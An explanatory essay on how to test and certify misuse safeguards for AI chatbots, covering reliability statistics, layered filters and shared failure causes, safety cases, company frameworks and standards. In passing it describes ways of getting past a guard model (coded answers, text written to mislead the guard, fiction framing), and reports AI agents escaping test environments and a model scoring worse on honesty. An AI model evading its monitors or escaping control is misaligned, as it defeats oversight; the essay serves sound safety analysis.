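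Mistakes by an automated judge increase the number of trials needed. With a judge that misses 23.6% of successful attacks, as FAR.AI's did, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 would take about 390 trials with no reported successes, instead of 300. The trials must also be independent. Testing 30,000 rewordings of the same 50 requests provides a lot of evidence about those requests but little about others.

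Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing is impractical for demonstrating the most demanding levels of reliability. By the rule above, showing that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take 340 years. If engineers changed the software after a failure, they would have to restart the test.

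Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could avoid the problem by running several versions of a program, each tested to a modest level, and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and proving independence at failure rates this low takes about as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a reasonable observer starts with no strong opinion about a program, and it runs for a year without failing, the observer should put the chance of another year without failure at only about one half. To believe in a far lower failure rate, the observer needs other grounds, such as the quality of the development process, the record of similar products or a mathematical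 proof. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such grounds could justify a figure like one in a billion.

Chatbot developers have one advantage in that sending 30,000 prompts to a model costs far less than flying an aircraft for 30,000 hours. Tests could therefore plausibly support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a well-defined kind of request. But each revision of the model or its filters puts the old evidence in doubt. The other grounds for confidence that Littlewood and Strigini mention are also weaker for a language model, which has no detailed specification that it could be proved to meet and few predecessors with a long record.

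### Attackers are not random trials

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble the demands the safeguard will meet in use. The Bureau of Indian Standards text likewise states that the result of any statistical test of an AI system depends on the test data being sufficiently similar to the data in operation. It suggests including rare but dangerous events in the test data more often than they occur in operation, in proportion to their risk.

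Attackers look for requests that make a safeguard fail, so it could pass 30,000 random trials and still have a weakness that they can exploit every time.

This is a good objection to reading a clean test as proof of resistance, but the statistics are still useful because a test can show that a safeguard falls short. An attacker can send plain requests too, so a safeguard that fails on 5% of them can't do better than that against an attacker who tries everything. Most of the people a safeguard is meant to protect also aren't attackers. A teenager who mentions suicide is not trying to get past a filter, so a representative sample of such conversations gives a fair estimate of how often the chatbot handles them badly.

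Testers can apply the rule to attackers instead of messages. If they recruited 30 people from a defined group, gave each of them 40 hours to work alone, and none succeeded, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such people would succeed in 40 hours. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 people.

Anthropic's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If 43 people had each worked separately for 40 of those hours, the result would show that fewer than about 7% of similar people could find one in 40 hours. This bound is useful but modest, and it would no longer hold once anyone published a working jailbreak.

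IEC 61508 leaves most of this problem to other standards. The draft third edition of Part 1 requires engineers to consider malevolent actions when they analyse hazards, but it sets no further requirements for dealing with them and refers to the IEC 62443 series on security, according to the British standards body BSI's page *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*. Even if an AI safeguard could earn a SIL, a buyer therefore could not use it to judge how well the safeguard resists a determined attacker.

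### What IEC 61508 says about AI

People in the field often repeat that IEC 61508 advises against AI. The claim comes from one row of a table in Part 3 of the 2010 edition, which grades software design techniques by SIL. In *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) take the row to mean that AI in general is not recommended from SIL 2 upwards, because it makes software harder to understand, predict and test. An engineer writing for the chip company Analog Devices reads it the same way in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, and adds that the standard gives no advice either way at SIL 1.

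The row's full name, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is narrower. It appears in the annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards text that goes through the tables of Part 3. On its face, the name covers the use of AI to correct faults in a running system, not every program that contains a trained model. Analog Devices also quotes the clause that explains the technique, according to which AI-based systems may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". This wording suggests that the clause was not meant to discourage AI altogether.

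The narrow reading is therefore better. A standards committee that wants a broad entry can write one, and *Railway Applications*, the European standard for railway software, has a row for artificial intelligence and machine learning in general. IEC 61508 also allows a developer to use a "not recommended" technique if the developer can justify the choice to the assessor.

None of this makes it much easier to certify a moderation classifier. Like DO-178C, the rest of Part 3 assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code back to a written specification. According to the annex, many of the standard's methods, including performance testing and failure analysis, also work for AI. But the coding rules are very hard to apply to a trained model, and even writing the specification can be a problem. The annex gives the example of a car that must detect all pedestrians, which is hard to specify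 because there are so many kinds of pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs. It is at least as hard to specify a classifier that must detect "all requests that could help someone make a weapon".

Engineers who recently studied the question agree that the gap is still open. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineers' institution IET, concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments because AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical systems. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the British nuclear regulator, attributes the difficulty to opaque decision-making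 and a general lack of specified behaviour, both of which limit what testing can achieve.

The technical report that India adopted offers a way to sort AI components into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the component with existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap.
- Class III: nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

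A program that compares uploaded images with the fingerprints of known abuse material would probably be in Class I. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. A language model that decides by itself whether to block a request is arguably in Class III for now, because its inputs are unlimited and its specification is a policy that experts interpret differently.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. According to BSI, the draft of Part 1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not cover Class III software, but it lets engineers assign a SIL to the hardware that runs such software, so a server could receive a SIL even though the model on it could not.

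Voting on Part 1 of the new edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to the Indian text, the row on fault correction is under review, but the summary of changes to Part 3 from IEC (2026) doesn't mention it. The summary does mention a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems. The three classes will probably matter more than whether the row is kept, because they address the question that people had been using the row to answer.

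### Three layers and one cause

If nobody can show that a single AI component is reliable enough, the practical alternative is to surround it with other protection. This is partly why Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. In a nuclear reactor, for example, defence in depth means metal cladding round the fuel, a steel vessel round the core and a containment building round both, so several barriers must fail before radioactive material is released.

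Engineers can build a dependable system from less dependable parts by layering them. Lohn notes that in the car industry, two components at the second of four safety levels can together meet the highest level if they are properly independent.

The reliability of layered safeguards depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those requests. If instead a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once, that cause alone lets through 1% of harmful requests. Each layer misses another 9% for independent reasons, and all three do so together on 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%, of requests. The total is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the figure for fully independent layers.

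Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor method. For k layers that each fail with probability p, and a shared fraction β (beta) of the failures, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ

| Number of layers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
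| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A fourth layer would barely lower the total in the right-hand column, because no number of layers can bring it below the 1% they all share. With three layers, reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a twentieth would lower the total to 0.6%. Developers who want better protection should therefore look for a different kind of layer before adding another of the same kind.

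The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster is a well-known example of a common-cause failure. The plant had several emergency generators in case it lost grid power. An earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment they depended on, so another generator in the same basement would not have helped.

Layers can also fail together without sharing a component, because requests that are hard for one layer to recognise tend to be hard for the others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and 10% are well disguised, and each of three layers misses 2% of the plain ones and 82% of the disguised ones. Each layer's average miss rate is then 10%, as before. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, about 5.5% of all harmful requests, nearly all of them disguised, get past all three. That is more than 50 times the 0.1%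 given by multiplying the three average miss rates.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this pattern in ordinary software in 1986. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

### A model guarded by a copy of itself

The extreme case is a chatbot whose answers are screened by a second copy of the same model. If each copy misses 10% of harmful requests and they share nine-tenths of their failures, the pair misses 9.0%, so the screening barely helps. If they share half, the pair misses about 5.3%.

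There are reasons to expect better than nine-tenths. The guard judges the chatbot's answers instead of writing its own, and it may not be given the story that a user told to get the chatbot to help. If a user gets instructions for a poison by asking for a scene from a novel, the guard may still classify the answer as a recipe for poison.

When the chatbot and the guard are copies of the same model, they learned from the same text and have the same gaps. If the model fails to identify a certain mixture as dangerous, the chatbot will describe it and the guard will approve it. A guard that can't decode an answer written in code can't flag it. An attacker can also ask the chatbot to include a passage in its answer written to make the guard misclassify it. An attacker with access to the model can learn a good deal about the guard by testing attacks on the chatbot.

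Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an AI monitor may supervise another AI component, but the developer should justify the arrangement by considering how independent the two are. The text lists ways to make them more different: separate development teams, different training data, different labelling rules and different kinds of AI technology.

Current safeguards follow this advice only in part. Anthropic's classifiers and probes use different evidence, but both depend on Claude models. Buying a guard from another company removes some shared causes of failure, but perhaps fewer than a customer would expect, because developers, including Roblox, use the same public data. A labeling error in one popular dataset could end up in several companies' products.

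Human review and account bans often depend on the classifier, although they look more independent because people make different mistakes from language models. If OpenAI's automated system flags nothing, for example, reviewers have nothing to read and no reason to close the account, so a single miss causes three of the layers to fail. Reports from victims, tips from other companies and random checks of unflagged conversations would help because they don't depend on the classifier flagging anything.

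### Measuring how often layers fail together

Developers do not seem to have published figures for how often their safeguards miss the same requests, and this cannot be calculated from each layer's miss rate alone. In Suleymanov's comparison, WildGuard missed 11.8% of harmful answers and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 31.6%. The share that both missed could be anywhere from zero, if they never missed the same answer, to 11.8%, if gpt-oss-safeguard missed everything that WildGuard missed. It would be 3.7% if their failures were independent. At 11.8%, a customer who ran both would get no more protection than from WildGuard alone.

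Related evidence suggests that independence is a poor assumption. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of many language models on standard test questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong answers, chance would give about 33%. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These were exam-style questions, not harmful requests, so the 60% can't be used as a value for β. The results do show that buying models from different suppliers doesn't ensure that their mistakes are independent.

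The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, which also suggests that layers of safeguards can fail together. Where a system had several layers between the user and a harmful answer, the jailbreak had to get past all of them. But the institute's experts were deliberately trying to get past every layer, so their success doesn't show how often layers fail together on ordinary requests.

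A developer could measure independence simply and directly by running every layer on the same harmful requests and recording each verdict, without letting any layer stop a request before the others have seen it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the refusal training and the output classifier each miss 100. If their failures were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same requests. If the developer counts 40, the classifier's miss rate on requests that got past the refusal training is 40%, not 10%. A customer needs this conditional miss rate to judge what the second layer adds.

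Suleymanov, Hu and others who test several guards on the same items already have each guard's verdicts, so they could publish the joint counts for each pair without running another test. The developer should also report the false alarms of the whole stack, because they accumulate across layers. If three layers each independently block 1% of harmless requests, together they block almost 3%.

Such measurements would face the limit that Butler and Finelli described, though they would require much less testing. To show with 95% confidence that three layers together miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, a developer would need to test about 3,000 such requests and find that at least one layer stopped each of them. It would need another 3,000 for each kind of harm it wanted to make the claim about, and a new set whenever a change to one layer might affect what the others miss.

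## Safety cases for AI safeguards

Even if a developer measured how often each layer of its safeguards fails, alone and together with the others, someone would still have to explain why the results mean that the product is safe enough to release. Regulators in several older industries require that explanation in writing and call it a safety case.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes this definition from the British Ministry of Defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses "acceptably safe" instead of "safe", which allows for some remaining risk.

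A hypothetical safety case for a school's homework chatbot shows the parts. The claim is that when pupils bring up self-harm, the chatbot gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The evidence is a test of 30,000 such conversations without a failure. The argument connecting them is that the test conversations resemble the ones pupils have and that the school runs the version the developer tested. A careful author also lists defeaters, the safety engineers' term for doubts that would undermine the argument. For example, if adults wrote all the test conversations, the test might miss failures caused by teenage slang. The developer would then have to test the chatbot on slang or narrow the claim.

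A test report on the same chatbot would give the 30,000 results without showing that they apply to the school. A company might commit in a policy to testing before every release, but the school could not learn the test results from that policy.

British nuclear operators must keep a safety case for each site, from design to dismantling. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain extended the approach to offshore installations, which can't operate until the regulator has accepted their safety case. The operator writes the argument because it knows the installation best, and the regulator's specialists check the argument for flaws.

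A safety case can also miss serious dangers. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they came to treat the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger.

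*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings about Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, where serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. AI developers face the same temptation to settle for formal compliance. The argument that chatbot safeguards must work because no catastrophe has occurred resembles the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

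### From attacker effort to expected harm

The most detailed public example of a safety case for misuse safeguards is hypothetical. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the safeguarded assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year.

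The developer starts by measuring the attacker's effort. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the protected assistant, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's). Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled.

Banning red-teamers would make these curves erratic, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. It bases the size of the penalty on the results of a second red team, which tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

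The next step converts effort into harm. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift.

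Safeguards enter the calculation only as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. Getting them past the safeguards takes E(r) more days, a figure that comes from the red team's curves. Writing pᵤ for the chance of success with the unprotected assistant and pₛ for the chance with the protected one,

pₛ(r/Q + E(r)) = pᵤ(r/Q)

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. By then some attackers will have given up.

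As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and each has a 10% chance of success if the person keeps going long enough and no chance otherwise. With an unprotected assistant, "long enough" means 60 days at five requests a day, or 300 requests. The red team's curves imply that getting 300 requests past the safeguards takes another 90 days.

| | Days needed | People who last that long | Successes per year |
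|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Protected assistant | 150 | 5% | 0.10 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.75 successes a year, and the protected one adds 0.05. If each success killed 1,000 people, the protected assistant would add 50 expected deaths a year, which the developer would compare with its limit.

The estimate can go out of date after release because many more people then look for jailbreaks. In the example, the red team therefore keeps working, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous trend within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. This reasoning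 fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

### The weakest premise

Clymer and colleagues present the finished case as a tree of claims, each supported by evidence. The evidence for some claims is fairly specific. For example, to support the claim that red-teamers are at least as capable as novice attackers, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success and gives them no shares in the company.

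Other branches have much less supporting evidence. The developer has to show that the test requests are representative, that the model's assumptions and inputs are conservative, and that the simulation's assumptions are too. The only evidence listed for any of these is "Expert assessment". The paper acknowledges that its uplift model relies on assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative".

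The weakest premise is the estimate of how long attackers will keep trying. A developer can hire a better red team or ask other experts to review the requests, but f(t) describes attackers, most of whom the experts have never met. This estimate also has a large effect on the result. If 20% of attackers in the table, rather than 5%, would last 150 days, the protected assistant would add 0.35 successes a year, seven times the original estimate, even with the same red-team results.

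Choosing pessimistic values only partly solves the problem, because overestimates multiply. A developer that overstated the number of attempts, the damage, the chance of success and the attackers' persistence threefold each would overstate the harm 81-fold. Clymer and colleagues warn that excessive caution amounts to "crying wolf" and needlessly burdens companies.

Three kinds of study would test the premise, each imperfectly:

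- Historians of terrorism and crime could record how long past attackers worked before they succeeded, gave up or were caught. The cases are few, and most predate chatbots.
- Developers could measure how many days users keep trying after a first refusal of a serious weapons request. The logs would understate persistence, because they lose track of anyone who switches accounts or products.
- Researchers could give volunteers a long, harmless laboratory task and a chatbot that refuses a random share of their questions. This would show whether refusals merely delay people, as the model assumes, or send them to another source. Volunteers may give up sooner than someone with a grievance.

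In the meantime, a developer could publish the point at which its claim fails. If the limit in the example were 0.1 added successes a year, the claim would hold as long as at most 7.5% of attackers lasted 150 days. Outsiders could debate whether 7.5% is plausible without seeing any dangerous material.

Even the inputs that researchers can measure are uncertain. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could supply p(t), but theirs couldn't establish whether chatbots helped its novices. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally more helpful than no model. That seems right, provided that anyone who quotes its output also states its assumptions.

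### What company frameworks promise

Most developers have published a frontier safety framework, which is less specific than a safety case. It is a company policy on how to identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so precise wording matters.

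*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. Stelling, Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

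| | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column shows the best score any company earned on each criterion, so a company could reach 54% by adopting the best existing practice for each one. The lowest figure in that column is for risk analysis, where even the best practice is limited. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can adopt governance practices from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

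The percentages depend on the evaluators' idea of a good framework, which comes from earlier work led by one of the paper's co-authors. They measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. A framework's score of 18% therefore doesn't measure how safe the company's product is.

The individual findings are more useful than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe". Without a defined risk limit, a developer can't state the top claim in Clymer's example. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pausing development, so it is hard to tell what would break those commitments.

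In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or a process for estimating it. They published the paper through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, but they speak only for themselves.

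Their other main complaint concerns tests that miss a danger. They quote the frameworks and insert the words they think are missing. Where Google DeepMind refers to models that "pose risks of severe harm", they add "we assess to" before "pose". The addition matters in practice because if a test wrongly indicates that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the framework doesn't call for the stronger safeguards, and their quality makes no difference.

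The criticism about missed dangers is sound, and Stelling's low scores for finding unknown risks support it. Collman and colleagues are less convincing when they write that jailbreak protections collapse within days or minutes and that there is no principled reason to expect this to change. The UK AI Security Institute later needed over seven hours of expert work to break a well-defended model, although it still broke every system it tested.

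They also want developers to publish numerical estimates of total risk, even if the numbers are guesses. A guess can look more scientific than it is, and Clymer's example shows how much of such a number may rest on opinion. But a developer that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable, and a published estimate lets other people find any mistakes in that judgement.

### The case for flexibility

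Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping some discretion. They wrote their first frameworks for models that didn't exist yet, and a rigid rule may require a test that has since become useless. A company may also break or reinterpret a rule if following it would put the company too far behind its competitors.

Anthropic rewrote its framework on roughly these lines in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy is built around a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

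GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. It leaves open whether the change will do good overall, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

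Both points have merit, but the argument for flexibility justifies less than Anthropic concluded from it. Not knowing which test is best justifies leaving the choice of test open, but not letting the company decide afterwards whether a poor result matters. British offshore operators have a lot of freedom in how they argue that an installation is safe, but the regulator can reject the argument. A Risk Report is closer to a safety case than the old framework was, because it concerns actual models, but Anthropic decides what to do about the report's conclusions.

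### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, after its agents had escaped their test environments and attacked another company, OpenAI proposed using safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

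*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. After the training team writes the case, a colleague from outside the team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

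The dissent report directly addresses the fault Haddon-Cave found, because it gives someone the job of disagreeing. How well it works will depend on whether an employee can safely write a damning report. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the guidelines but worries that they list risks one by one, which leaves out the risks nobody thought of. Collman and colleagues had made the same complaint about the older frameworks.

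The proposal is also narrower than its title might suggest, because it covers training and excludes deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. It mainly addresses models that misbehave or escape, so it doesn't provide a safety case for the filters and bans meant to stop malicious users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends part of the approach to release. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next.

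OpenAI's leaders have since gone further, proposing that companies should prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set threshold of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

### When the model changes

A safety case applies to one version of a system. Change control rules determine which new checks a modification requires. Aviation developers must get modified software approved again, and the traceability that DO-178C requires helps them work out what to re-check.

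Medical device makers in the United States follow a similar rule. A company that brought a device to market through the common 510(k) route must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a smaller change, it records why no application is needed. Makers of devices that contain AI can also submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the regulator approves the plan, they can make those changes without applying again.

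Clymer's hypothetical developer does something comparable. It retrains its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, which is too often to repeat the whole evaluation each time. The red team therefore tests a system that is patched in the same way, so the evidence covers the patching process as well as one version of the classifiers.

Replacing the model itself is a bigger change, and its effect differs from one piece of evidence to another.

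| Evidence | After a new model replaces the old one |
|---|---|
| Time a banned user needs to open a new account | Still valid if the identity checks are the same |
| Error rates of the input classifier | Mostly valid if the classifier and policy are the same |
| Error rates of the output classifier | Doubtful, because the new model writes different answers |
| Refusal rates, and results from probes inside the model | No longer valid |
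| Hours needed to find a jailbreak | No longer valid |
| Help that an unprotected model gives a novice | No longer valid, and probably too low |
| How long attackers keep trying | Mostly valid, unless a more capable model attracts more determined people |

Most of the results that expire are expensive to produce, and recent experience suggests that even a small update can change them noticeably. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests of honesty and of staying within the limits of a task. OpenAI cancelled the release. Those tests measured the model's own conduct rather than misuse by users, but they show that a successor can be worse than the model it replaces and that re-testing can catch it.

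Developers' rules on when to re-test are looser than those in aviation or medicine. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies, found that evaluations typically took place during training and before and after deployment. OpenAI's December 2023 framework required new evaluations whenever effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms, more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows whether a smaller increase is harmless. The rule also concerned the model's capabilities, so a change to a filter would not have required new evaluations under it.

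Developers do publish new test scores with major releases, and sometimes other evidence. In an account of safety work on models that carry out long tasks, OpenAI describes adding new safeguards and replaying a small set of episodes in which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

Replaying old failures is good practice, and software engineers routinely do it as regression testing. It works only for failures the developer already knows about, so a new model also needs a red team that is free to look for new ones. A short change record with each release would give outsiders more information. It would list which safeguards had changed, which tests the developer had repeated, and which older results the developer still relied on and why. A customer could then tell whether the seven hours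 of expert work behind a safeguard's reputation were spent on the model now on sale or on one since withdrawn.

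## Standards for testing safeguards

A change record is useful only to a customer who can interpret the tests it lists, and each developer picks its own tests and definition of failure. Other industries solve this problem with standards. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed rules for anyone to apply repeatedly. Companies can usually choose whether to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

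A standard can govern how a manufacturer is managed, how a product is tested and what result the product must achieve. A bicycle helmet factory may follow ISO 9001, a management standard that requires it to define its procedures, record faults and correct them. Under the test method in EN 1078, the European helmet standard, a laboratory fits the helmet to a dummy head and drops it so that it hits an anvil at just under 20 km/h. To pass, the deceleration of the head must stay below 250 times the acceleration of gravity.

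A parent buying a helmet needs to know how it was tested and what result counted as a pass. ISO 9001 certification alone is not enough, because a factory could meet that standard and still consistently make bad helmets.

Most of the documents that AI developers can follow today are closer to ISO 9001 than to EN 1078.

| Document | What it governs | What it requires of a safeguard | State in December 2026 |
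|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | A process for assessing and reducing risk | Available since December 2023 |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Management, with suggestions for testing | Nothing binding | Available since July 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Design and test methods | Nothing binding | Available since January 2024 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Management, with duties to test | Resistance to misuse, by the developer's own criteria | Open to signatories since 2025 |
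| EN 18286 | Management | A quality management system | Harmonised in October 2026 |
| Other harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act | Various | Not settled | In preparation |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Test method, with grades | Few unsafe answers, for a good grade | At version 1.4 |

### A certificate without a miss rate

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO 9001 to organisations that build or use AI. According to Adelard's summary, the standard calls for a structure for governing AI projects, a process for identifying and reducing risks, and continuous review. An outside body can inspect and certify the organisation.

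ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum miss rate, the share of dangerous requests a filter fails to catch, and contains no test for measuring one. Suppose two certified companies sell homework chatbots. Each tests its self-harm filter every quarter, has a named manager who reviews the results, and keeps the records. The first company's filter misses 2% of dangerous requests. The second company's filter misses 30%, which its own policy accepts. A third certified company monitors only complaints from schools and has never measured a miss rate. All three could keep their certificates by following the processes they have set themselves.

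Adelard's report, for example, includes a note that the firm worked under a quality management system certified to ISO 9001. This gives readers some reason to believe that a colleague checked the report, but it doesn't show how many mistakes remain.

A certificate of this kind still has some value. A company with no process for recording its failures will probably repeat them.

### Duties without numbers

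NIST, the American government's measurement institute, wrote its Generative AI Profile as a voluntary supplement to its general framework for AI risk. One of the profile's many suggestions is to check regularly whether people can get round a system's safety measures. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it carries more legal weight because signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models.

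*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares both documents with established practice. Both documents call for model evaluations, independent assessors under certain conditions, and monitoring after release. The Code also requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin in case people circumvent or disable the safeguards. Developers must reassess the risk after adding safeguards. If it is still unacceptable, they must add more safeguards, halt the release or withdraw the model.

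The Code sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties. It calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, but doesn't specify which attacks to test or the maximum rate at which they may succeed. The developer can express the remaining risk as a probability or as a word such as "moderate". Two developers could therefore test similar safeguards, reach opposite conclusions about whether they are good enough, and both comply.

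The guidance on management is more specific. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, interprets the part of the Code on who within a company is responsible for risk. The company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer could complete the report's detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities without learning whether its filter works.

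ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report with the three classes of AI component, covers methods. According to Adelard, it discusses how to use AI within a safety function, how to use conventional functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and how to verify the result. Someone designing a moderation classifier could learn from it, but no one can certify the classifier against it, because ISO and IEC technical reports provide information and don't set requirements.

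### Europe's harmonised standards

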